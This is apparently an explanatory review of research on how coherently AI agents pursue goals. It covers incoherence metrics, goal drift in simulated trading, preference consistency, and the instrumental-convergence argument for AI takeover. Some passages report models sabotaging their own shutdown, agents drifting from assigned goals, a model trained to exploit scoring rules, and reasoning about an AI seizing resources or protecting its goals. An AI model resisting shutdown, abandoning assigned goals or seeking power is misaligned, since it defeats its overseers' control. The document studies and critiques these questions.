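The choice between comparing runs and looking within one matters for the two agents in the web shop. Hägele and colleagues use a formula for software that can be applied to a single pass-or-fail test. If an agent passes in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p), and so the error-incoherence is p. If nine of ten copies of Agent A get the pages below 2.0 seconds and one runs out of time, their error-incoherence is 0.9. If ten copies of Agent B all compress, restore, cache and undo for five days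 and finish at 3.4 seconds, they all fail, so their error-incoherence is 0. B's fault is that it undoes its own work within each run, which a comparison of final results across runs can't detect.

#### Random choices made on purpose

Another commenter points out that randomness is often optimal. In rock, paper, scissors, the only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose each move with probability one third. An agent that plays this way makes different moves in identical rounds, although its strategy and aim stay the same. Anyone who scored the moves by their variance would treat skilled play as noise. The commenter adds that a language model used for creative writing would be nearly useless if it always wrote the same thing.

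This criticism mostly doesn't affect the published figures, because the scored tasks had fixed targets and no opponent. In the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for the probability that each option was correct, so an unsure model could report the same probabilities every time instead of guessing. The criticism would become serious if someone applied the measure to negotiation or computer security, where an agent can lose by being predictable.

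Another complaint is that a single number combines different kinds of failure. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the aggregate contains at least three, with different causes and remedies. The earlier distinction between terminal coherence, fit and plan stability gives a similar reason for caution, since a failure of any of them could make an agent's results vary.

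### The size trend, measured again

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem with the results on size. They made up four sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the code Hägele and colleagues had released. The last column, which isn't part of their calculation, gives the number of answers that differ from the most common one.

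| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 of 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 of 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 6 of 9 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, even though each departs from its usual answer only once. The model that is usually right even scores higher than one that chooses at random.

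The reason lies in how the code averages the answers. When each answer is a single letter, the average that the code uses falls almost entirely on the most common letter. Let g be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that match the most common answer. Graham and colleagues show that, apart from a constant that cancels out, the error is roughly 1 − g, the squared bias m − g and the variance 1 − m. For one question, then,

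error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g).

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. For the model that is usually wrong, the ratio is (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125. Using another formula wouldn't remove the asymmetry. Hägele and colleagues also report results with the Brier score, which adds up squared differences between probabilities. With that score, the same two models would get about 0.89 and 0.11.

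Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model and a large one each answer ten hard questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions, and answers each of the other five correctly six times out of ten. It makes 70 errors, of which 20 are departures from its usual answer, so it scores 0.29. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question, and answers each of the others correctly nine times out of ten. It makes 19 errors, of which 9 are departures, so it scores 0.47. The large model departs from its usual answer less than half as often, but its error-incoherence is higher because it makes fewer consistent errors, which count only in the denominator.

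Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. They scored the answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads its answers more evenly over the options
- how often two answers to the same question differ
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
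- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

All four alternatives were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. On the same questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families. The four alternatives also decreased as model size increased on GPQA.

The original score is still defensible as a description of errors. A model that is right eight times out of nine makes its one mistake against its own habit, so that mistake is inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein says the measure concerns only what a model's errors consist of, not how many there are. So the score's rise with model size on hard questions doesn't show that larger models behave less consistently. In these three families, larger models behaved more consistently, and in two of them a larger share of the remaining mistakes went against the model's habit.

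This objection applies less to the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longer, and a fall in accuracy alone tends to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose.

### Contradictions that are hard to excuse

Graham and colleagues also question whether varied answers show incoherence, since a coherent model's answers may vary for two reasons, one of which is ambiguous instructions. They describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to finish a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models may have interpreted the unclear instructions differently in different runs.

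The other reason is indifference. A model without a preference must still pick an option if the format requires it, and slight cues may determine which one. In a study by Mazeika and colleagues, models chose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and picked each country with a certain probability. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 switched between two set answers in almost every run when they asked it about being disconnected. That might reflect conflicting goals, but it might equally reflect an unclear question or the lack of a third option.

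To limit both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers. In one, someone who has had four beers wants to drive home. Models could answer in their own words, and a model that declined every time counted as consistent. Each model answered each question 20 times. Another language model, acting as judge, then sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. The level observed here is the position a model takes.

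They summarised the groups by their entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising *e* to the power H turns this into an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if a single answer contradicts the other 19.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 effective positions. They took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

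Models that researchers had further trained on narrow material did much worse. Safety researchers use such models as *model organisms*, stand-ins with a deliberate flaw to study. One of them, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 effective positions, and its 20 answers to "Who are you?" split into five incompatible identities. Another was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier research had described it as adopting his persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?" This looks more like a habit of mentioning Hitler than a character with its own aims.

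These results matter for claims that a model organism has a bad goal, because such claims assume the goal is fairly stable. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that, in a separate test, existing model organisms had markedly less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and that they follow instructions less well. Lost ability may explain some of the contradictions, but not all of them, because some contradictory models lost no ability. Among those that did, the model trained on insecure code lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and another trained to exploit scoring rules lost 20.

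The ordinary models' good scores also call for caution, because companies probably train their models to give uniform answers to questions about drunk driving or escaping human control. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions could favour such models, and they say that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent.

### Wording, positions and preferences

One of the checks Graham and colleagues ran on their judge shows how much the level of description matters. They converted every answer into an embedding and used a program to group answers with similar embeddings. On average, the 20 answers to a question formed 6.3 clusters by embedding but only 1.5 groups by compatible position.

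Both methods assessed the same answers. "No, call a taxi" and "Please leave the car and ask a friend for a lift" could easily fall into separate clusters, but they express one position on driving after four beers. The figure of 6.3 also depends on how close two embeddings had to be to share a cluster, and a looser limit would give fewer clusters. Still, the embeddings formed more than one cluster in 1,325 of the 1,400 cases (95 per cent) where the judge found more than one position. Embeddings therefore seldom missed a contradiction, but they also separated many answers that agreed.

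This affects how to read the free-text result from Hägele and colleagues, who found that embeddings of answers about AI safety generally varied more when models reasoned for longer. The models may have taken more varied positions or expressed the same positions in more varied ways, and we can't tell which from the embeddings alone.

A model's positions are closer to its aims than its wording is, but a model can state a position without acting on it. Other studies try to get closer to terminal goals by testing whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. According to Graham and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues gave models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit improved steadily as models got larger, the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis predicts.

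However, those utility functions may not describe lasting preferences. Graham and colleagues cite work by Ajayi and colleagues, who improved the option a model had chosen by adding more of what made it attractive. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better A to B, but models at every level of ability often did not. They also cite Trhlik and colleagues, who found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task, and Zhou and Ackerman, who found that a model's stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks.

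## Whether AI agents keep a goal while their plans change

An agent may answer a question the same way twenty times and still lose track of its task after a month of work, so some researchers have followed agents through long tasks or compared their choices across situations. They use three kinds of evidence about an agent's goals. An *assigned goal* is what somebody tells the agent to pursue. A *stated preference* is the option it picks when asked to choose. A goal *inferred from action* is the one that best predicts what the agent does. These can differ. For example, the shop's owner may assign Agent A the goal of fast pages, A may say when asked that it prefers sharp pictures, and its commands that week may still fit the goal of speed best.

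### Drift from an assigned goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure, over a long run, from its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in four language models, each managing a portfolio for an invented investment firm. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell. The researchers cited Dennett's intentional stance, judged the agents by their trades, and made no claims about their internal workings.

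They needed to tell drift from a mere change of means. Before the runs began, they sorted the stocks into two groups, one that served low emissions and one that served profit. An agent could switch from one low-emission company to another every quarter without affecting its score. They also ran each agent with no pressure on it, to see how it pursued the goal when left alone, and scored only the difference:

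drift through actions = share of available money put into the right group without pressure − the same share in the test.

If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. Unspent money lowers the share, so an agent that held back cash to wait for a better price would also appear to drift. Arike and colleagues defend this by saying that they repeatedly reminded the agents to invest most of their budget.

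For 30 quarters, the agents then received news of the fund's troubles and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which ordered them to change goals. When the instructions simply stated the assigned goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every model when the researchers added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

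A high drift score shows that an agent left its assigned goal, but not what it pursued instead. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which companies train their models to show. One email, for example, argued that the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit. If an agent's ultimate aim was to help whoever wrote to it, low emissions would have been a subgoal that it dropped when the emails suggested something else would help more. That agent would have a high drift score but still be terminally coherent.

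*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives this reading some support. It reports that three models readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. If the agents had merely lost track of their instructions, they should have broken instructions for and against these values about equally often. The researchers note that their analysis of causes was limited.

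### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. They gave the agent the goal of low emissions but told it to seek profit first, as a temporary step towards that goal. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain value and then switch to pursuing low emissions. By then, more than 95 per cent of its portfolio was in the profit group.

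Buying those stocks was legitimate until the fund reached the threshold, so the researchers scored only the ten quarters that followed. In effect, they applied a standard that Cohen and Levesque proposed in 1990. As *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) summarises it, an agent should keep a goal while pursuing it, and drop the goal once it achieves it or recognises that it is impossible.

A second score measured drift through inaction. It was the share of the final portfolio still in the profit group, minus the same share in the run without pressure. Suppose an agent starts the last ten quarters with 100 million euros in profit-group stocks, puts the 10 million it receives each quarter into low-emission companies and sells nothing. If prices stay level and the portfolio in the run without pressure contains no profit-group stocks, the agent scores 0 for actions and 100 / 200 = 0.5 for inaction.

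Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 for drift through actions in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, and showed only minimal drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for actions. When nobody was pressuring it, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no profit-group stocks after the switch, but the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of them it failed to sell.

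Haiku's behaviour looks more like a failure of fit between levels than like intrinsification. It resembles a shop agent that switches from images to database queries but leaves a nightly compression job running. An agent that had come to pursue profit for its own sake would probably have invested its new money for profit too. Unclear instructions don't easily explain the behaviour either, because Haiku was told to sell the high-emission stocks.

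The evidence that GPT-4o mini's goal changed is better, though not conclusive. The model bought the wrong stocks as well as keeping them. When the researchers combined the switch with pressure and asked at the end what goal it was following, its answer conflicted with its assigned goal in a large majority of runs. But a model can also infer such an answer from its record of trades.

#### Copying what came before

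Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because their instructions are far back in the context or because they copy the behaviour already in it. They first replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a fragment of text). Drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone explains little. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless sentences. Agents went wrong more often as the number of these replies grew. The models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst here, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

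Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with newer models. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right group − money in the wrong group) / total money.

When the fund has invested everything, drift is the share of its money in the wrong group. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and let drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

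This result suggests that a deeper aim such as helpfulness does not explain all drift. The new model had resisted the same kind of pressure before, and the main difference this time was another model's record of giving in, so copying is a better explanation. However, the effect varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, nearly all the models recovered after taking over under the same kind of pressure.

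Most of the newer models also identified the right goal after a temporary one had ended, but had trouble acting on it. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in the longest version of that test, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, as Haiku had done. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their instructions required the agent to use its whole budget, including current holdings. In a test under pressure, GPT-5-mini kept to its goal when the instructions included that requirement and drifted when they didn't. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of vague instructions.

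A single score can't separate these causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the intention is missing from what the model later reads, from *binding drift*, in which the intention is still there but the model loses track of which objects it concerns. Reminding the agent of its goal might fix commitment drift, but it may not help with binding drift, because the agent may already be able to recite the goal.

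#### Useless keys and half-full nets

In simpler games, a subgoal can still influence an agent when it serves no purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moved around a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to its assigned goal. It fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. A learned association between keys and progress might explain this. It can't be a habit left over from earlier in the same task, because the agent never needed the key in that version.

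People hold on to subgoals too long as well. In one experiment, people filled fishing nets with three kinds of sea animal and often stuck with the current net long after another had become the better choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, possibly because it chose worse replacements when it switched. Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, switched more often than the task required. The assigned goal stayed the same throughout, so these are differences in plan stability.

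All these tests depend on researchers knowing in advance which actions serve which goal, and outside a simulation they may not know. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish acceptable adaptation, such as setting new priorities after fresh intelligence, from pursuit of a misread intention. The distinction was easier to make in the trading test because the emails did not change which companies had high emissions.

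### Vending-Bench and the limits of a final balance

Another approach is to look at the agent's results and ignore its choices. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the agent has to keep working for a long time, and performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to Menon and colleagues, even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

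The test assigns the agent a goal but lets it choose any plan. The agent can change suppliers or prices every day without losing marks, as long as the business does well. This avoids mistaking a change of plan for incoherence. Keeping the daily work simple also helps, because if an agent can order stock and set a price in its first week, a later failure presumably isn't due to lacking those skills.

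Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a related test of vending businesses, notes that a final outcome alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

A year-end total can leave out a lot about how an agent behaved. In a made-up example, four agents each run a machine that should earn 20 dollars a day, and each ends the year 2,000 dollars short.

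| What the agent did | What failed |
|---|---|
| Stopped caring about sales with 100 days left and spent them redesigning labels | Terminal coherence |
| Wanted sales all year, but forgot its orders and left the machine empty for 100 days | Memory |
| Kept ordering popular drinks, then cancelling the orders to save money | Fit between levels |
| Ran an orderly business on a mistaken estimate of what customers would pay | Only its beliefs |

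The balance is the same in every row. In a competition, the agent might also have done nothing wrong but been outperformed by a rival. A high balance is more informative, since an agent is unlikely to run a profitable business for a year by accident. But we still can't tell from the balance whether the agent wanted profit for its own sake or because it was told to pursue it.

Researchers have begun to record more than the outcome. *AutoVend* lists evaluations that measure progress along the way, compare skills in different parts of a business, or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Tracing losses would quickly identify the agent with the empty machine. Telling the first agent from the fourth would also require knowing what each believed when it made its decisions.

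### Utility functions fitted to stated preferences

Some researchers skip the assignment and ask models to choose between outcomes. This is how Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, obtained the utility functions that fitted larger models' answers better. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the method, it covered 23 models and 500 outcomes written as short texts. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little from one choice to the next:

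P(picks i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of the variation, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the difference between the averages equals the square root below it, the model should pick i about 84 per cent of the time. An occasional contradictory answer doesn't refute the fit, because the formula treats it as random variation.

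The fitted functions also stayed consistent after translation into seven languages and changes of wording. This is evidence of a pattern in stated preferences, and three studies from 2026 examine how far it extends.

#### Better versions of the same option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from that collection and wrote six variants of each, three less desirable and three more desirable. A set might range from a religious minority being free to pray at home to being free to worship anywhere. They had the model choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A set of seven results passed only if the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

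On average, 59.5 per cent of the sets passed across 16 model configurations. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. So a model may prefer A to B and an improved A to A, yet prefer B to the improved A, which is a cycle like the one that makes a money pump possible.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. One changed answer out of 20 can fail a whole set. They therefore also counted how often a model's choices showed a statistically reliable trend towards the better versions. The two measures move in opposite directions when the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering:

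| Model | Sets that never fall: no reasoning → reasoning | Sets with a reliable trend: no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence more than size does, but the last column suggests that reasoning may have made the models firmer in their choices without making them more responsive to improvements. A set also passes if the model gives the same answer at every level. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share of reliable trends, 58 per cent.

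Being firm can be coherent. Someone who would always save a life before improving a library need not waver as the library gets better. So the pass rate partly measures how lopsided the comparisons are.

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the Mini model, with or without reasoning, which is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim about size. However, three models from one company are weak evidence for a general trend, and companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The results better support a broad ordering of preferences, since a model's choices were still fairly predictable from how desirable each version was, even for comparisons the researchers had left out of the fit.

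*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a related weakness in choices about money. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the language models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Under the choice model that the researchers fitted, those odds should not have changed.

#### The same question inside a different task

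Trhlik and colleagues had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For 50 outcomes, the broad order across subjects stayed the same, but finer rankings within a subject changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed, by a median factor of 2.47. After a shift of that size, a model that had treated ten lives in one region as equal to one in another might instead treat about 25, or only four, as equal to one.

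In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the writing task significantly altered their choices in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama 3.1 model's changed least often, in 15. Rewording the prompt had much less effect than changing the task.

These results undermine the idea that one fitted function describes what a model values in every context, but they don't show that the models lack a steady aim. A model that always tries to write what suits its readers would praise different countries in a school essay and a video script. Its stated preferences would then be means to doing the assigned task well, and an observer who treated them as terminal goals would wrongly conclude that the model's terminal goals were unstable.

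#### Whether a preferred outcome motivates

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect how well a model works. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

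| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" writer or translator, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

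The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The last row is some evidence against this, because a promise to fund something harmful lowered the quality of their work. But companies train them to avoid contributing to harm, so the models may have reacted this way without believing the promise.

Preferences can also influence action in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So stated preferences sometimes predict what a model recommends or declines to do, but they are a poor guide to what it will work harder for.

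### Shutdown resistance and the wrong goal

Inferring goals from actions can also lead to mistakes, as the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues illustrates. Graham and colleagues observe that the models' sabotage of the shutdown, taken at face value, looks like self-preservation.

A model that is switched off can't finish the problems it has to solve, so staying on could have been a subgoal of the assigned task. The first experiment alone couldn't distinguish this from a desire to stay on for its own sake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped to separate the two explanations by using clearer instructions, under which the resistance to shutdown largely disappeared.

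Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a goal of self-preservation would resist shutdown in 80 per cent of runs under either wording, while a model with a goal of completing its assignment would resist in 80 per cent of runs under the unclear wording and 5 per cent under the clear one. Runs under the unclear wording can't help distinguish the two models, because both resist equally often. Under the clear wording, the odds that the model's goal is to complete its assignment rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 each time it allows the shutdown and fall by a factor of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 each time it resists.

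The second experiment removes most of the reason for attributing self-preservation to these models. It doesn't prove they have none, since a model with a weak wish to stay on might give it up when the instructions are plain. An observer could test the explanations further by sending the shutdown order after the model has solved the last problem, because a model that only wanted to finish would then have no reason to resist.

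*Instrumental Choices* (2026) makes a similar separation in its test of whether agents take tempting shortcuts. The instructions state the task clearly but never tell the agent to take the shortcut, which it has to discover from notes, logs and other files. Two versions of the test permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. An agent that takes the shortcut only where it helps is probably using it as a means of completing the task. If an agent takes it equally often in both versions, the assigned task can't explain the choice.

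## Which premises of the risk argument need a fixed ultimate aim

An agent that resists shutdown for the sake of some other goal is a central figure in the classic argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. *Steady aim.* A very capable AI will pursue some terminal goal steadily.
2. *Conflict.* That goal will conflict with human interests.
3. *Convergence.* Most such goals give the AI reason to gain power and resist interference.
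4. *Competence.* The AI will be able to succeed despite obstacles, including human opposition.

Much of the material comes from Bostrom. In one of his examples, an agent's only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People might be a threat, and their bodies are certainly physical resources. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence wouldn't prevent an agent from caring only about pi. The thesis allows for a conflict with people, but it doesn't show that one is likely or that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent any particular goal.

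Sohl-Dickstein divided the argument differently when he proposed the hot mess hypothesis in 2023. In his version, people build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, and then far more intelligent ones. These machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have, so a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. He pointed out that the step about effectiveness assumes the machines will be *supercoherent*, meaning much more coherent than any person or institution.

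That step combines a steady aim with competence, but an agent can have one without the other. An agent might want the same thing for years and be bad at getting it, or it might be very good at getting whatever it currently wants even though its aims change from day to day.

### How long the goal has to last

The steady-aim premise requires terminal coherence, but only for as long as the harmful scheme takes. An agent with a 2 per cent chance each month of replacing its terminal goal has an 89 per cent chance of keeping that goal for six months (0.98⁶) and a 30 per cent chance of keeping it for five years (0.98⁶⁰). Goal drift over months of work would therefore make an agent much less likely to carry through a five-year scheme, but would hardly affect its chance of carrying through one that takes a weekend.

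The premise doesn't require a single simple goal either. An agent that wants both fast pages and sharp pictures, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other, can be terminally coherent. The goal also doesn't have to stay in one machine. Bostrom observes that software agents could copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own designs, so it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. If a program hands a half-finished plan to a successor with the same goal, the relevant coherence is that of the whole series of programs.

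A goal may last because nothing changes it. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, several participants expect future systems to be steady because AI companies want systems that can work on one long task without losing track of it. That is a good reason to expect systems to pursue assigned goals steadily, but a weaker reason to expect a steady terminal goal that nobody assigned. Bostrom gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on what companies want to build.

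### Whether an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible and begins to wonder whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. The agent would judge this change by how many paperclips would result, and it would presumably make fewer if it stopped caring about them.

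Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would then offer it better deals. It might also have reason to please others who care what goals it has. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And it might delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision.

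The 2021 paper on orthogonality adds a case in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and gives it an ultimatum to switch to preserving ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, then judged by its current goal, the paperclip maker should give that goal up.

#### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns means-rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls instrumental rationality. An agent violates means-rationality only by failing to take a required means to a goal it has. According to Southan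 and colleagues, an agent that abandons its goal never does this, because it can take every step the goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day without pressing the button, then leaves the wall unfinished on the second day because she no longer cares about it. On the paper's account, she was never instrumentally irrational.

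The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and had to press the button to get one. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need later, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal, so she hasn't failed at any goal she has. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it fails to take the necessary means, whether or not it later fails at something it still wants.

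The critic seems to be right, because the paper's reason for the exception would excuse too much. Suppose a man wants to finish a novel but stops taking the medicine that keeps him alive. He dies before finishing it, and then he has no goals to fail at. If that doesn't excuse him for skipping the medicine, losing her goal shouldn't excuse Marian for ignoring the button.

The dispute also depends on what it means to have a goal. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion contrasts two quantities an agent might maximise:

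E[ Σ V₀(sₜ) ] and E[ Σ Vₜ(sₜ) ].

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's present way of valuing states, and Vₜ is its way of valuing them at time t. An agent that maximises the first quantity judges the whole future by its present values, so it has reason to protect them. An agent that maximises the second would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. For instance, the paperclip maker could rewrite itself to want exactly as many paperclips as already exist.

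Southan says the argument doesn't assume either kind of agent and makes no prediction about what an AI will do. Keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve that goal. Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational. Southan also finds it plausible that an AI might preserve its values because it judges the future by its present ones, but notes that this assumes more about the AI than Bostrom's thesis was meant to.

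Even if the timing argument succeeds, it removes only one reason for accepting the steady-aim premise. That premise requires the goal to last, and a goal can last even if the agent does nothing to protect it. The argument would weaken the convergence premise more, because that premise includes goal protection among the forms of resistance we should expect from almost any agent.

### Many values instead of one goal

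A different objection is that no flexible intelligence could have the kind of goal the argument describes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that evolution gave living things many partly independent ways of evaluating a situation. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness often indicates poison. Hunger, fear and curiosity respond to other things, and nothing combines these evaluations into a single number. These values often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint and then, once the hunger has eased, remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen considers such inconsistency useful because competing values moderate the extreme solutions that any one of them would lead to alone.

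Heylighen thinks an agent with a single overriding goal would also be less intelligent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, and how the measures against them might interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. The number of combinations soon exceeds what any physical computer could search. He thinks language models avoid this problem because they have absorbed human values from text and consider only the steps those values make plausible. He expects that a model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't propose using people as raw material.

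This is a good objection to supercoherence but a weaker one to the steady-aim premise. An agent with many values can still pursue one project for years, as people do when they build companies or fight wars. Heylighen attributes conquest to a competitive drive that AI lacks because natural selection didn't shape it. But the convergence premise doesn't rely on drives. Bostrom notes that people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to stay out of trouble.

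The point about combinations affects an agent that insists on the best possible plan, but an agent that only needs a plan that works can deal with the termites when they appear. Learned plausibility also probably does not rule out every harmful step, since the language models that sabotaged their own shutdown in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues had learned from human text too.

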